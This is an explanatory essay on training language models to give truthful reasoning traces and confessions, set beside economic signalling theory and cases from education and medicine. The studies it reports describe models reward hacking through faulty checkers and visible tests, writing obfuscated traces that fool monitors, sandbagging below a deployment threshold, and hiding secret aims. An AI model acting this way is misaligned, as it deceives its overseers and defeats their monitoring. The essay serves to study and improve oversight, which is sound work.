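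## Rewards meant to make a trace more truthful

OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid grading reasoning traces. Other researchers grade them deliberately, but reward traces from which a reader can learn more about the model's behaviour. A process reward model favours correct steps, whereas these rewards can favour a trace that discloses a bad reason over one that gives a respectable but false reason.

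To reward a truthful trace, a developer needs something to check it against. One design uses the answer the model then gives, and another uses the model's answer to an altered version of the question. OpenAI asks the model for a separate report afterwards and has a judge score that report for honesty, without grading the trace.

### How much a trace tells about the answer

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A weather forecast carries no information if forecasters predict rain equally often before wet and dry days. For a reader who already has the question, the mutual information between the trace and the answer is:

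information = average of log(probability of the answer given the question and the trace ÷ probability of the answer given the question alone)

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turned this quantity into a reward. Their model makes 16 attempts at each question, as R1-Zero did, and each trace earns:

reward = log(probability of the answer after its own trace) − log(average probability of that answer after each of the 16 traces)

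The researchers then adjust the reward for the length of the answer and cap the result. Suppose an answer is 80% likely after its own trace and after three others, but only 10% likely after the remaining 12. Its average probability across the 16 traces is 27.5%, so the reward before adjustment is about 1.07. If the answer is 80% likely after all 16 traces, the reward is zero.

The reward compares the trace only with the model's own answers, so nobody has to know whether the answer is right or the trace is honest. It still discourages one kind of pretence. In one of the training tasks, a faulty checker accepted any negative number as the solution to a hard mathematics problem, so a model could write a plausible derivation and then answer −1. But if the model answers −1 whatever it has written, every trace predicts −1 equally well and none earns the reward.

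In another task, the model wrote programs that had to pass two tests it could see, so it could write code that handled only those two cases. In a third, it translated theorems into Lean, and any statement that compiled would pass, even a meaningless one. A second model monitored the traces, and the model in training received a higher reward when the monitor found no cheating, which is the kind of pressure that encourages obfuscation.

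On the programming task, the monitor's reward reduced cheating for about 400 training steps, but then the model went back to cheating with traces that fooled the monitor. When Anwar and colleagues added the information reward, the model stopped cheating over the 1,500 steps of training. On the mathematics task, cheating never became common. On the Lean task, the model cheated less than before but didn't stop, and the monitor's accuracy held up less well.

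The researchers also tried a reward that used correct labels for whether each attempt had cheated. The information reward used no such labels, but it left the monitor about as accurate on the programming and mathematics tasks. When the model was rewarded only for the task, its traces on the mathematics and Lean tasks became misleading, which is further evidence that rewards on answers can affect ungraded reasoning.

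Scores for coverage, or how complete a trace is, are less informative. On a scale from 0 to 4, coverage on the programming task rose from 1.7 with the task and monitor rewards to 2.6 with the information reward. On the mathematics task, coverage was 3.3 with or without the information reward, although only one of the two models had learned to fool the monitor.

### What the information reward misses

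A trace can carry information about an answer without carrying the information that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues show that the total divides into two parts, which in the programming task would be:

information about the code = information about whether it cheats + other information about the code

A trace that listed the program's variable names would add only to the second part. Training could therefore raise the total without helping the monitor, although the two generally improved together in these experiments.

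The researchers also tested whether a model would exploit the formula if told about it. They trained GPT-OSS 120B for 500 steps on graduate-level science questions. When they told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information score was about a quarter higher. When they described the formula more fully and explained how to exploit it, the share was 26.0%.

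A judge model found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of these traces, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game it. The copying is a reason for slightly more caution, because the model changed its traces to suit the reward even though it rarely wrote about doing so. Stating an answer twice is not dishonest, however.

A more serious failure appeared when a smaller model had to solve equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044 while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, it left out steps, fooled the monitor almost every time and solved about 60% of the equations. The researchers then added the information reward in five runs:

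- In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step.
- In three runs, it still fooled the monitor some of the time, for instance by writing mistakes that it ignored when it calculated the answer.
- In one run, where the monitor had instructions to tolerate missing steps, the model wrote traces that the monitor could not interpret. It earned the highest information score of all, but did very badly on the equations.

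The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code counts as informative if the model itself can use it. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, but they have not tested this.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if a reader can use it to predict how the model would answer a different question. In their main experiments, the question includes a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the two possible answers. Scoring takes four steps:

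1. The model writes a trace and answers the question with the cue.
2. It answers the same question without the cue.
3. Another model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the model answered without the cue.
4. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

Researchers can check whether the cue changed the model's answer by running the model again without it. Suppose the model answers B with the cue and A without it. A trace that hides the cue's influence leads the simulator to predict B for the run without the cue, which is wrong. The model also can't succeed by always admitting that the cue influenced it. If it would have answered B anyway, a trace that attributes the answer to the professor leads the simulator to predict A, which is also wrong.

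When a trace fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence directly. The researchers keep the rewritten version only if the simulator then predicts correctly. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

One question was whether a woman had done something morally unacceptable by eating the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving. The user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B wrote that this was minor and answered no, without acknowledging that the user's opinion had affected its answer. After training, it still deferred to the user but disclosed this, writing that her conduct would typically count as unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

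This trace contains a true prediction about the model, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model learned from traces rewritten by a writer who knew what the reader needed to find. It may therefore have learned to add an accurate statement about itself to an answer it had already chosen, which would make the statement performative but still useful.

### Gains with cues and without them

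Hase and Potts score the simulator's predictions with the square root of g-mean², the product OpenAI uses. For GPT-OSS 120B, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator identified 87% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer, up from 12% before training. It wrongly attributed the answer to the cue in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

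Instructions alone helped much less than training. Describing the test to a different model, Qwen3-235B, and asking for reasoning that would pass it raised the score by 11 points, while training the same model raised it by 36. The model's accuracy on the questions usually fell by only one or two points.

A version without rewritten traces, in which the model sampled eight attempts and learned only from the simulator's verdicts, needed more than ten hours to reach a score that the main method reached in two. Its traces grew from 137 words to 187 on average, while the main method's stayed about the same length. Longer traces already tended to be more faithful, so rewarding faithfulness also rewarded length.

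The weighting of the reward also gave the model an unwanted incentive to let cues change its answers. A trace earns extra credit if it corrects a simulator that has seen only the answer, which happens mostly when the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept the influence of cues roughly constant, and warn that a larger weight can increase it.

The results were much weaker when another model wrote the altered questions freely, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four question sets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from more informative traces. There was no gain on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge.

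### Confessions after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a report that the model writes after its answer. The model is prompted to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate judge rewards the report only for honesty, and that reward does not affect the reward for the answer. A model can cheat on a test, keep the reward for passing it, and earn a second reward by admitting that it cheated.

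A student may lose marks for her answers to questions about her essay, and a doctor's written reflections may be used in court. By contrast, OpenAI doesn't penalize a model for an admission during training, though its method doesn't stop a developer from acting on what a confession reveals.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, not just those that broke an instruction. A figure of 4.4% would therefore mean that the model failed to admit 22% of its misconduct if it misbehaved in 20% of responses, but only 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%.

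The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model complied. OpenAI argues that an honest report backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a false one that convinces the judge. To test this, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge, which was bad at counting, became less accurate at spotting failures. The confessions still became more honest, and eventually the model admitted its failures nearly 100% of the time.

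Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that solving a task can be hard even when admitting failure is easy. A judge that can't count every sentence reliably can still check one sentence when the confession points to it. Honesty earns more whenever:

chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that the judge accepts a false denial

If the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, the model does better by confessing, even though half of its lies would succeed.

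The same inequality shows when the method could fail. In the discussion under Barak and colleagues' post, one reader imagines subtle tampering that the judge would notice only 0.1% of the time if the model stayed silent, but would misunderstand 5% of the time if the model explained it. Silence then succeeds in 99.9% of cases and honesty in 95%, so the reward favours silence. The model could confess to small faults instead of the tampering and still appear candid.

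The team replied that it is exploring stronger judges and a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering. With the reader's numbers, if an accepted confession earns 1 and a misunderstood one earns 0, the penalty for a detected omission would have to be about 49 before honesty earned more reward. If the judge noticed 6% of the tampering, honesty would earn more without any extra penalty.

### Where confessions fell short

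Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already seldom confessed to things it hadn't done. When it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to write that its behavior had violated an instruction, and less likely to write that it was unsure.

Confessions about sandbagging appeared to get worse. In this test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it was trying to stay below the threshold. The motive matters because a wrong answer could also be an ordinary mistake. The motive is also harder for a judge to check than the wrong answer, particularly since the team's judge doesn't see the reasoning trace.

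Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to the monitors in OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. In many cases, a monitor with a confession did worse than one with a trace, though the confession sometimes helped. Many of these tests concern the influence of hints, while confessions report broken instructions. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no trace, which would be useful if future traces become shorter or harder to read.

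A confession comes from the same network as the answer, so training one could change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) protects the model's ordinary behaviour by training a small set of additional weights to produce the honest report. These weights stay switched off while the model writes its answer. But the developer still has to decide which reports are honest.

### From checked cases to unchecked ones

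All of these designs are meant to produce honesty in cases where nobody checks it. Confessions and the information reward need no labels, but the judge can verify a confession's admissions more easily than its denials, and the information reward doesn't test whether a trace's claims are true. Hase and Potts can check only the influences they think to vary.

Their method carried over well to similar cases. The scores below, out of 100, are for questions with cues. GPT-OSS 20B trained only on MMLU questions. Qwen3-235B trained separately on cues in favour of an answer and cues against one.

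| Model | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | MMLU | 51 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | School science questions | 55 | 90 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Everyday ethics | 36 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Medical examinations | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | Cues for an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | Cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |

The last row is surprising because the model had trained on the same cues, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. It fitted the training questions perfectly but barely improved on new ones. Training on cues also didn't help with the freely altered questions, or vice versa. Hase and Potts conclude that developers may need to train on many kinds of question.

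Another of their experiments suggests why. They put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen, and could only guess which cue to discuss. Without information about what a reader will want to predict, a model has no basis for choosing which of its many reasons to report. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that a model may confess honestly only about what developers think to ask.

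*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence of transfer, using training examples instead of a reward. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They knew the right answers, so they could be sure which admissions were true.

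They then gave the model long tasks with a second aim that it was told to keep confidential. In one, it had to book conference flights only with American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. The untrained model always denied having a second aim. After training, it nearly always admitted the aim, and it claimed one it didn't have at most 1% of the time. By asking further questions, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

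Admitting a secret aim is very different from admitting a wrong answer in a geography quiz. But the secret aims were written in the model's instructions, so it only had to report them. An aim acquired during training might be harder for it to identify. Direct questions about secret aims also worked better than questions about harm, so the result depended partly on what the interrogator asked.

There is less evidence of transfer for the information reward. In their main experiments, Anwar and colleagues tested models on the same kind of task the models had trained on. The reward worked with several models, but that doesn't show whether a model trained on programming would write more informative traces on another subject, such as medical advice.

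Developers may have no real examples of rare and serious misconduct to train on. The reader who criticised confessions also raises this problem, and adds that a model may know almost for certain when it is no longer in training. Its admissions of small faults could then be a poor guide to what it would report after a serious one.

### Losing information through style

Training can also change traces in ways nobody intended. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) taught models to vary the style of their mathematical reasoning, using no examples of hiding anything from a monitor. When a small open model trained this way carried out a covert side task, its traces revealed less about the task than before. Average g-mean² fell from 0.94 to 0.68, even when the model was not told to hide the task.

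Shorter traces explained only part of the loss of information. Side tasks that required written reasoning remained easier to detect. Asking the model to be transparent recovered much of the lost information.

Yong and colleagues trained the models on examples and left reinforcement learning for future work, so their result doesn't show that DeepSeek's reward for using one language made R1's traces less informative. But it gives developers a reason to measure monitorability after any training on the wording of traces, however harmless the wording seems.

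### Longer training

A researcher who stopped the programming experiment after 400 steps would have wrongly concluded that rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor reduced cheating. With the information reward, the improvement lasted for the full 1,500 steps, and for 2,000 on the mathematics task. These tests are useful, but the models had only 7 billion parameters and the tasks offered fairly simple ways to cheat.

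Hase and Potts trained for up to six rounds, by which time the models had fitted the training examples. They didn't combine this with further training for correct answers, though a commercial developer almost certainly would. Such training could preserve the models' new habit of admitting outside influence, or weaken it if those admissions tended to accompany wrong answers.

OpenAI's weak-judge experiment is the best evidence that confessions can improve while the answers get worse, but it used a form of cheating that is easy to verify once the model admits it. The company describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. Barak and colleagues want to add confessions to all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning. At that scale, a model would have far more attempts to find a denial that the judge accepts.

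## When a rewarded record still carries information

Rewarding confessions makes honesty the better choice only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. Economists worked out a similar condition in the 1970s, when they asked why employers pay more for qualifications that may not make anyone better at the job.

### What a signal has to cost

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can see how much education applicants have but cannot tell in advance how productive they will be. Spence calls education a signal because applicants can choose to get more of it, and age an index because they cannot change it. A signal separates productive applicants from the others only if the others must spend more money, time and effort overall to get it. If everyone must spend the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

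In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he gets no education, while a more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so she gets 1.5 units. The employer can then identify the more productive workers perfectly by their education, although in this example it teaches them nothing. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would separate the two groups.

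Drafts can work in the same way. A student who writes an essay over two weeks produces drafts with almost no extra work, while a student who bought the essay has to write them backwards from the finished text. If that takes a whole evening and the drafts earn only a few marks, she may not bother, and drafts remain good evidence that a student wrote the essay. A chatbot that writes three plausible drafts in a minute removes most of the difference in effort. The teacher could ask for ten drafts, but that would make more work for the honest student than for the one with the chatbot.

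Even a signal that works can be wasteful. If half the workers are of each kind and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the threshold at 1.5 units, the productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education and the others get 1, so both groups are worse off than they were without the signal. A pupil who would rather build his product at once but draws four pages of sketches for the marks similarly loses time and effort, however much the examiner learns from the sketches.

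Spence adds that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because it may be easier to acquire for people with one ability but not for people with another. A well-organised pupil can easily produce a neat design folder, so the folder may be good evidence that she is organised but poor evidence that she is inventive. The government's strategy group made a similar complaint.

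In Spence's model, employers learn how productive each worker is some time after hiring, and they change their wage offers if education no longer predicts productivity. Teachers seldom get this kind of feedback. A teacher who accepts invented drafts may never learn that they were invented, and could keep trusting drafts long after they have stopped being informative.

### Quality and gaming ability

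Spence's workers differ in one respect, and the better ones always find signaling easier. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) let people differ in two. Each person has a natural action, which is what she would do without a reward, and a gaming ability, which determines how readily she does more when rewarded. Her gaming ability may be high because she is skilled at manipulation, has more to gain from it or minds it less. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

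A simplified version shows why. Let *q* be the amount of evidence of good work that a student's record would contain if nobody graded it, and *x* the amount in the record she hands in. Each unit of *x* earns her *m*. Going beyond *q* has a cost, which rises faster the further she goes and is lower if her gaming ability *g* is higher:

payoff = *m* × *x* − (*x* − *q*)² ÷ (2 × *g*)

She adds material until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at:

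*x* = *q* + *m* × *g*

In the full theory, the reward depends on what readers infer from the record, so a record they distrust earns less. The simplified version instead fixes the reward at *m* per unit.

Suppose one student does better work (*q* = 5, *g* = 1) and another is better at gaming (*q* = 3, *g* = 3).

| Reward per unit, *m* | Record of the better student | Record of the better gamer | Share of the variation in quality that records explain |
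|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 20% |

The last column describes a whole class in which quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The records then have a variance of 1 + *m*², and the share that comes from quality is 1 ÷ (1 + *m*²). The rest comes from gaming ability, and it grows from 20% at *m* = 0.5 to 80% at *m* = 2, where the teacher can learn a great deal from the records about who is good at making them.

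If every student had a gaming ability of 2, each record would grow by the same 2*m*, and the teacher could subtract this amount to recover every student's quality exactly. Records lose information when students differ in gaming ability. If the standard deviation of gaming ability fell from 1 to 0.5, records would explain 50% of the variation in quality at *m* = 2, instead of 20%. A school could reduce these differences by teaching all its students how examiners read a folder, though every folder might then get longer.

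Quality and gaming ability may also be correlated. At *m* = 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 50% to 75%, because the students who game best also tend to do the best work. A correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 25%. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, suggest that the correlation is positive for school tests, since better-off pupils tend to have better preparation and more coaching. They think it could be negative for online sellers, because those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

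*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more people see a record can make it less useful to those who already read it. Similarly, trainers could learn less from trainee doctors' reflections once the trainees imagined a barrister reading them too. The match is loose, because additional readers in the theory strengthen an existing incentive, whereas the trainees faced conflicting ones. Their trainers wanted to read about mistakes, but the trainees feared that lawyers would punish them for those mistakes.

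### A test in Brazil

Higher stakes do not always make a record less informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied the ENEM, a Brazilian exam for pupils finishing secondary school. At first it measured the quality of schools and mattered little to the pupils. From 2009 the federal universities, among the most selective in the country, began to use it for admission, some immediately and others five or more years later. The researchers could therefore compare pupils who took the same exam with different stakes.

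When the universities adopted the exam, the gap in average scores between private-school and public-school pupils widened by about 10%. Scores rose especially at private schools that built their curriculum around test preparation. But the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed at university and graduated. The correlations rose by 10% to 30%, so a correlation of 0.20 would have become 0.22 to 0.26. Predictions improved even among students on the same degree programmes, so high scorers getting into better programmes does not fully explain the result.

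This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts less information about what pupils would have done without the stakes. Universities want to know how applicants will do in their courses, and a pupil who can prepare hard for an exam may also be able to do so for a degree. In this sense, the ability to game the exam was partly what universities were looking for. Reyes and colleagues found that private-school pupils had improved across a wide range of skills, and most in those that best predicted success at university.

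The exam also limited the ways to game it. Pupils answered 180 questions and wrote an essay over two days, so preparing mostly meant learning to answer questions. A student who writes a separate draft just to satisfy her teacher may learn much less from it. Inventing a believable design history probably takes some understanding of design, but a model that leaves out a sentence about cheating shows nothing a monitor would value.

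### Giving the record less weight

A grader who expects gaming can still choose how much the record counts. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik consider a grader who bases each mark on the record, multiplied by a weight, and wants the mark to be as close as possible to the student's quality. A larger weight makes better use of an informative record, but it also gives students more reason to inflate the record.

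Suppose that quality and gaming ability are again unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that the reward per unit equals the weight. A grader who has seen only ungraded records starts with a weight of 1. Students respond by gaming, and only half the variation in the next records reflects quality, so she cuts the weight to 0.5. Students then game less and the records improve, so she raises it to 0.8. She keeps adjusting, to 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually settles at about 0.68, because that is the best weight for the records that students produce when the weight is 0.68.

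She would do better still with a weight of 0.59. A small cut from 0.68 barely worsens her estimates from the records she has, because 0.68 was already the best weight for those records. The cut also reduces gaming, which improves the records. By Frankel and Kartik's formula, the average squared error is 0.318 with a weight of 0.68 and 0.289 with a weight of 0.59, about 9% lower. With the original weight of 1, the error is 1.0 even if she allows for the average inflation, which is no better than ignoring the records and giving everyone the average mark.

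Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes some discipline. Students now game so little that their records would justify a weight of 0.74, but a grader who raised the weight in response would be on her way back to 0.68. An examination board can commit itself by publishing the marking scheme in advance. Competition makes such restraint harder, because, as Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that uses credit data less than its rivals do puts itself at a disadvantage. An AI developer that forgoes a useful training signal may fear the same.

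The correction is modest in most versions of the model. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the weight the grader would otherwise choose. Both weights fall towards zero as gaming gets easier, so with either one the grader would nearly ignore a record that takes almost no effort to fake.

This advice assumes that gaming is pure waste. Frankel and Kartik note in their slides on *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020) that the record deserves more weight if the extra work is productive, and less if the grader also wants to spare people the effort of gaming. If she mainly wants to identify who is good at gaming, the advice reverses, and she should give the record more weight than she would settle on by adjusting.

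OpenAI and Anthropic try to give reasoning traces zero weight in training by hiding them from graders. In Frankel and Kartik's model, zero is never the best weight, because the grader gets perfect records but doesn't use them. A developer, however, can use ungraded traces for other purposes, such as deciding whether to release a model. Zero weight in training is therefore much more attractive to a developer than to a teacher who uses drafts only for grading.

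### Making honest work the best choice

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a scoring rule can lead people to choose the kind of effort the evaluator wants. In their main example, a student can study, which raises both her test and homework scores. She can also cheat on the test or copy her homework, each of which raises only one score.

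Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and her homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises her grade the most. If both scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to her average, and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. When points add up this simply, studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

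This works because the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and another 40 of copying to match one hour of studying. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, she would need only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total, and no weighting could persuade her to study. In general, studying can win only if:

(points from studying ÷ points from cheating) + (points from studying ÷ points from copying) ≥ 1

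The left side is how many hours it takes to fake what one hour of honest work produces. It is 1.33 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule can induce the desired effort without penalising better scores, a simple weighted sum can too. A teacher who cannot meet the condition with drafts and essays therefore needs another kind of evidence, because a more elaborate rubric for the same documents will also fail.

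Suppose an essay takes ten hours to write honestly, and a chatbot can produce the essay and its drafts in half an hour. The teacher marks the essay, the drafts and a conversation about them. The condition then holds only if a student who used the chatbot needs at least nine and a half hours to prepare for the conversation, which seems unlikely for a ten-minute talk. But the model covers only students who care about nothing but the mark. Many real students also care about the essay, or about being honest, and would write it themselves anyway.

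The model assumes that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort raises each score, and that the student divides a limited amount of effort optimally. Real teachers know much less, and students often put off work until the night before it is due. Kleinberg and Raghavan also doubt that keeping the scoring rule secret is a reliable solution, because people can infer much of it from the decisions and insiders have an advantage.

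The step-scoring experiments by Cheng and his co-authors offer a rough parallel. Planning without solving earned high step scores but could not produce a correct final answer. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent training from collapsing when the step scores were summed. This second kind of evidence helped keep training stable when the weakest step counted most, which left the model less to gain by inflating its step scores.

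### The seven cases compared

None of these studies directly measured how much effort it took to fake a record, so the third column below is a judgement based on what people and models did.

| Case | What earned the reward | Cost of faking compared with doing | Whether anyone could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design folders | Evidence for every stage of a prescribed process | Low on paper, higher with live recording | Live recording showed the order of work | Pages for the examiner among pages the pupil used |
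| Doctors' reflections | Enough entries showing learning | Low for a safe entry, while candour about a mistake seemed dangerous | Partly, from patients' records | Entries for the quota and missing mistakes |
| Drafts in writing courses | Handing in a draft | Low, and lower still with a chatbot | Partly, with version histories and questions | Drafts unrelated to the essay, or finished essays called drafts |
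| Step-scored mathematics | High scores for steps | Very low for additional steps | Final answers yes, steps only through a fallible grader | Padding, splitting, merging and empty replies |
| Reasoning after the answer is settled | Mostly correct answers | No need to fake anything | Partly, from activity inside the network | Text that often changed nothing |
| Traces graded by accident | Mainly answers, though some graders saw traces | Probably low for leaving out an admission | Only for behaviour that the tests covered | No clear damage at OpenAI, mixed results at Anthropic |
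| Rewards for truthful traces and reports | Traces that predict answers, or honest confessions | Higher, if the check works | Yes for known cues, less so for motives | More informative accounts, with uneven transfer to new cases |

In several of the cases with the most obvious performative process, records were both easy to fake and weakly checked. The seven cases differ in many other ways, so the table cannot show which factor mattered most. Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence, such as the one between paper folders and live recording, which involved similar pupils and tasks. Live recording verified the order of the work but not whether the pupils' doubts were real, so pupils could still fake those.

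The doctors' case reverses Spence's condition. A trainee who has made no serious mistake can easily write a harmless portfolio entry, and so can a trainee who hides one. The trainee who admits a mistake takes the risk. Foreign-trained doctors seemed to feel this risk most strongly, so a frank portfolio might partly reflect how safe its author felt.

A model can continue reasoning after its answer is settled without any gaming. Puduppully and colleagues describe an early training method called STaR, in which a model writes many reasoning traces and researchers train it on those that reach the right answer. An invalid trace with the right answer passes this filter as easily as a valid one. Valid traces are also no easier to produce, so passing is weak evidence of sound reasoning, even though the model has done nothing to deceive anyone.

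### Students and models

Spence's applicants may get an education simply because it pays, without thinking of themselves as signalling. Students, however, can think about what a grader wants before they receive any marks, and can decide not to provide it. Training can produce similar behaviour in a model without any such thought. Doctors changed their portfolios because of a false belief about the e-portfolio's role in a trial. In training, the rewards the program actually gives can change a model even if the developer never intended them, as in the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

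Guidance affects people and models differently. A regulator that doctors trust can reassure them by explaining how it uses their notes. A developer that says it does not grade traces still has to inspect the reward code. But the difference is narrowing, because current models can also respond to a description of a reward, as GPT-OSS did when it repeated its answers.

Models also get many more attempts. A student who hands in three drafts for each of ten essays receives 30 judgements. In the runs by Cheng and his co-authors, a single pass through 8,000 problems with eight attempts at each produced 64,000 scored solutions. If a trick appeared in one solution in a thousand and the grader wrongly rewarded it, the grader would do so about 64 times in that pass. Most students would never find such a weakness on their own, but schools can find it over many years because teachers remember which folders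 did well and advise the next class accordingly.

Researchers can run a model again without a hint, replace one step in its trace or read its internal activity, none of which they can do with a student. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a question can influence an answer either directly or through the trace. If all the relevant information passes through the trace, then anyone who knows the trace learns nothing more about the answer from the question. The paper also compares how sensitive the answer is to the words of the question and to the words of the trace.

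Even a trace that passes this test can give false reasons. In the loan experiment, most of nationality's influence seems to have gone through traces that never gave it as a reason. A trace can also contain enough information to determine the answer even if the model didn't use the trace to reach it.

Internal measurements also have limits. Li and colleagues warn that their method may miss beliefs that the network stores in a less direct form. In their causal analysis, they report the largest effect from several intervention strengths, which may make the effects look larger than they would at any single strength. Outsiders can apply such methods only to models whose internal activity they can read.

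A model can't tidy up its internal activity for a reader, so that activity may resemble what Spence called an index, a trait its bearer can't alter. The resemblance could disappear if a developer made the reward depend on a probe, because training changes the network. The model might then learn to avoid whatever the probe detects while continuing to misbehave.

### Where the theories fit training poorly

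An employer who has met a thousand applicants can learn whether educated ones tend to be more productive. A developer usually trains one model, and its 16 attempts at a problem all come from the same network, so they are not equivalent to 16 applicants who each have their own quality and gaming ability. The 50% at *m* = 1 measures how well records separate the members of a class, so it does not directly apply to a single model.

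Grading could make reasoning traces less informative even when they all come from one model. The teacher of a class whose students all game equally well knows how much inflation to subtract, but a monitor that sees only the trained model's traces has no record of what they would have contained without grading. Cheating may also be easier to leave out of the trace on some tasks than on others. That variation could make it harder to tell honest attempts from dishonest ones, much as differences in students' gaming ability make their drafts harder to judge.

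Training also has no obvious counterpart to a student's effort. Inventing a page may take a pupil an evening, but a longer trace reduces a model's reward only if the extra text lowers its score or the developer penalises length. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a limited amount of effort and a fixed list of scores. A model that can keep adding rewarded steps fits neither assumption well.

However, a model may be unable to carry out a complicated plan that it keeps out of its trace. A dishonest model would then have to give up its plan to produce a clean trace, while an honest model would give up nothing, which is the difference that Spence's condition requires. That difference shrinks as models learn to do more without writing, which is a reason to take OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra seriously even if nobody graded its traces.

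In the simplified version of Frankel and Kartik's model, grading changes the record but not the quality of the work. Training changes both. When Uesato et al. rewarded correct steps, the solutions seem to have become sounder as well as more acceptable to the grader. Giving the steps less weight could have reduced that benefit along with any gaming.

These theories also describe the state a process eventually settles into. Training may stop long before that or pass through a misleading stage, like the temporary drop in cheating that Anwar and his co-authors saw when they rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor. A developer could not use a theory of the final state to predict how long such a stage lasts.

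Finally, Spence's employer learns from every round of hiring, but a grader used to train a model is often trained on labels collected beforehand and then stays fixed while the model changes. A trick that earns an undeserved high score once can therefore keep working. Retraining the grader on the model's latest solutions would make training more like Spence's market, but only if someone could tell which solutions were sound.
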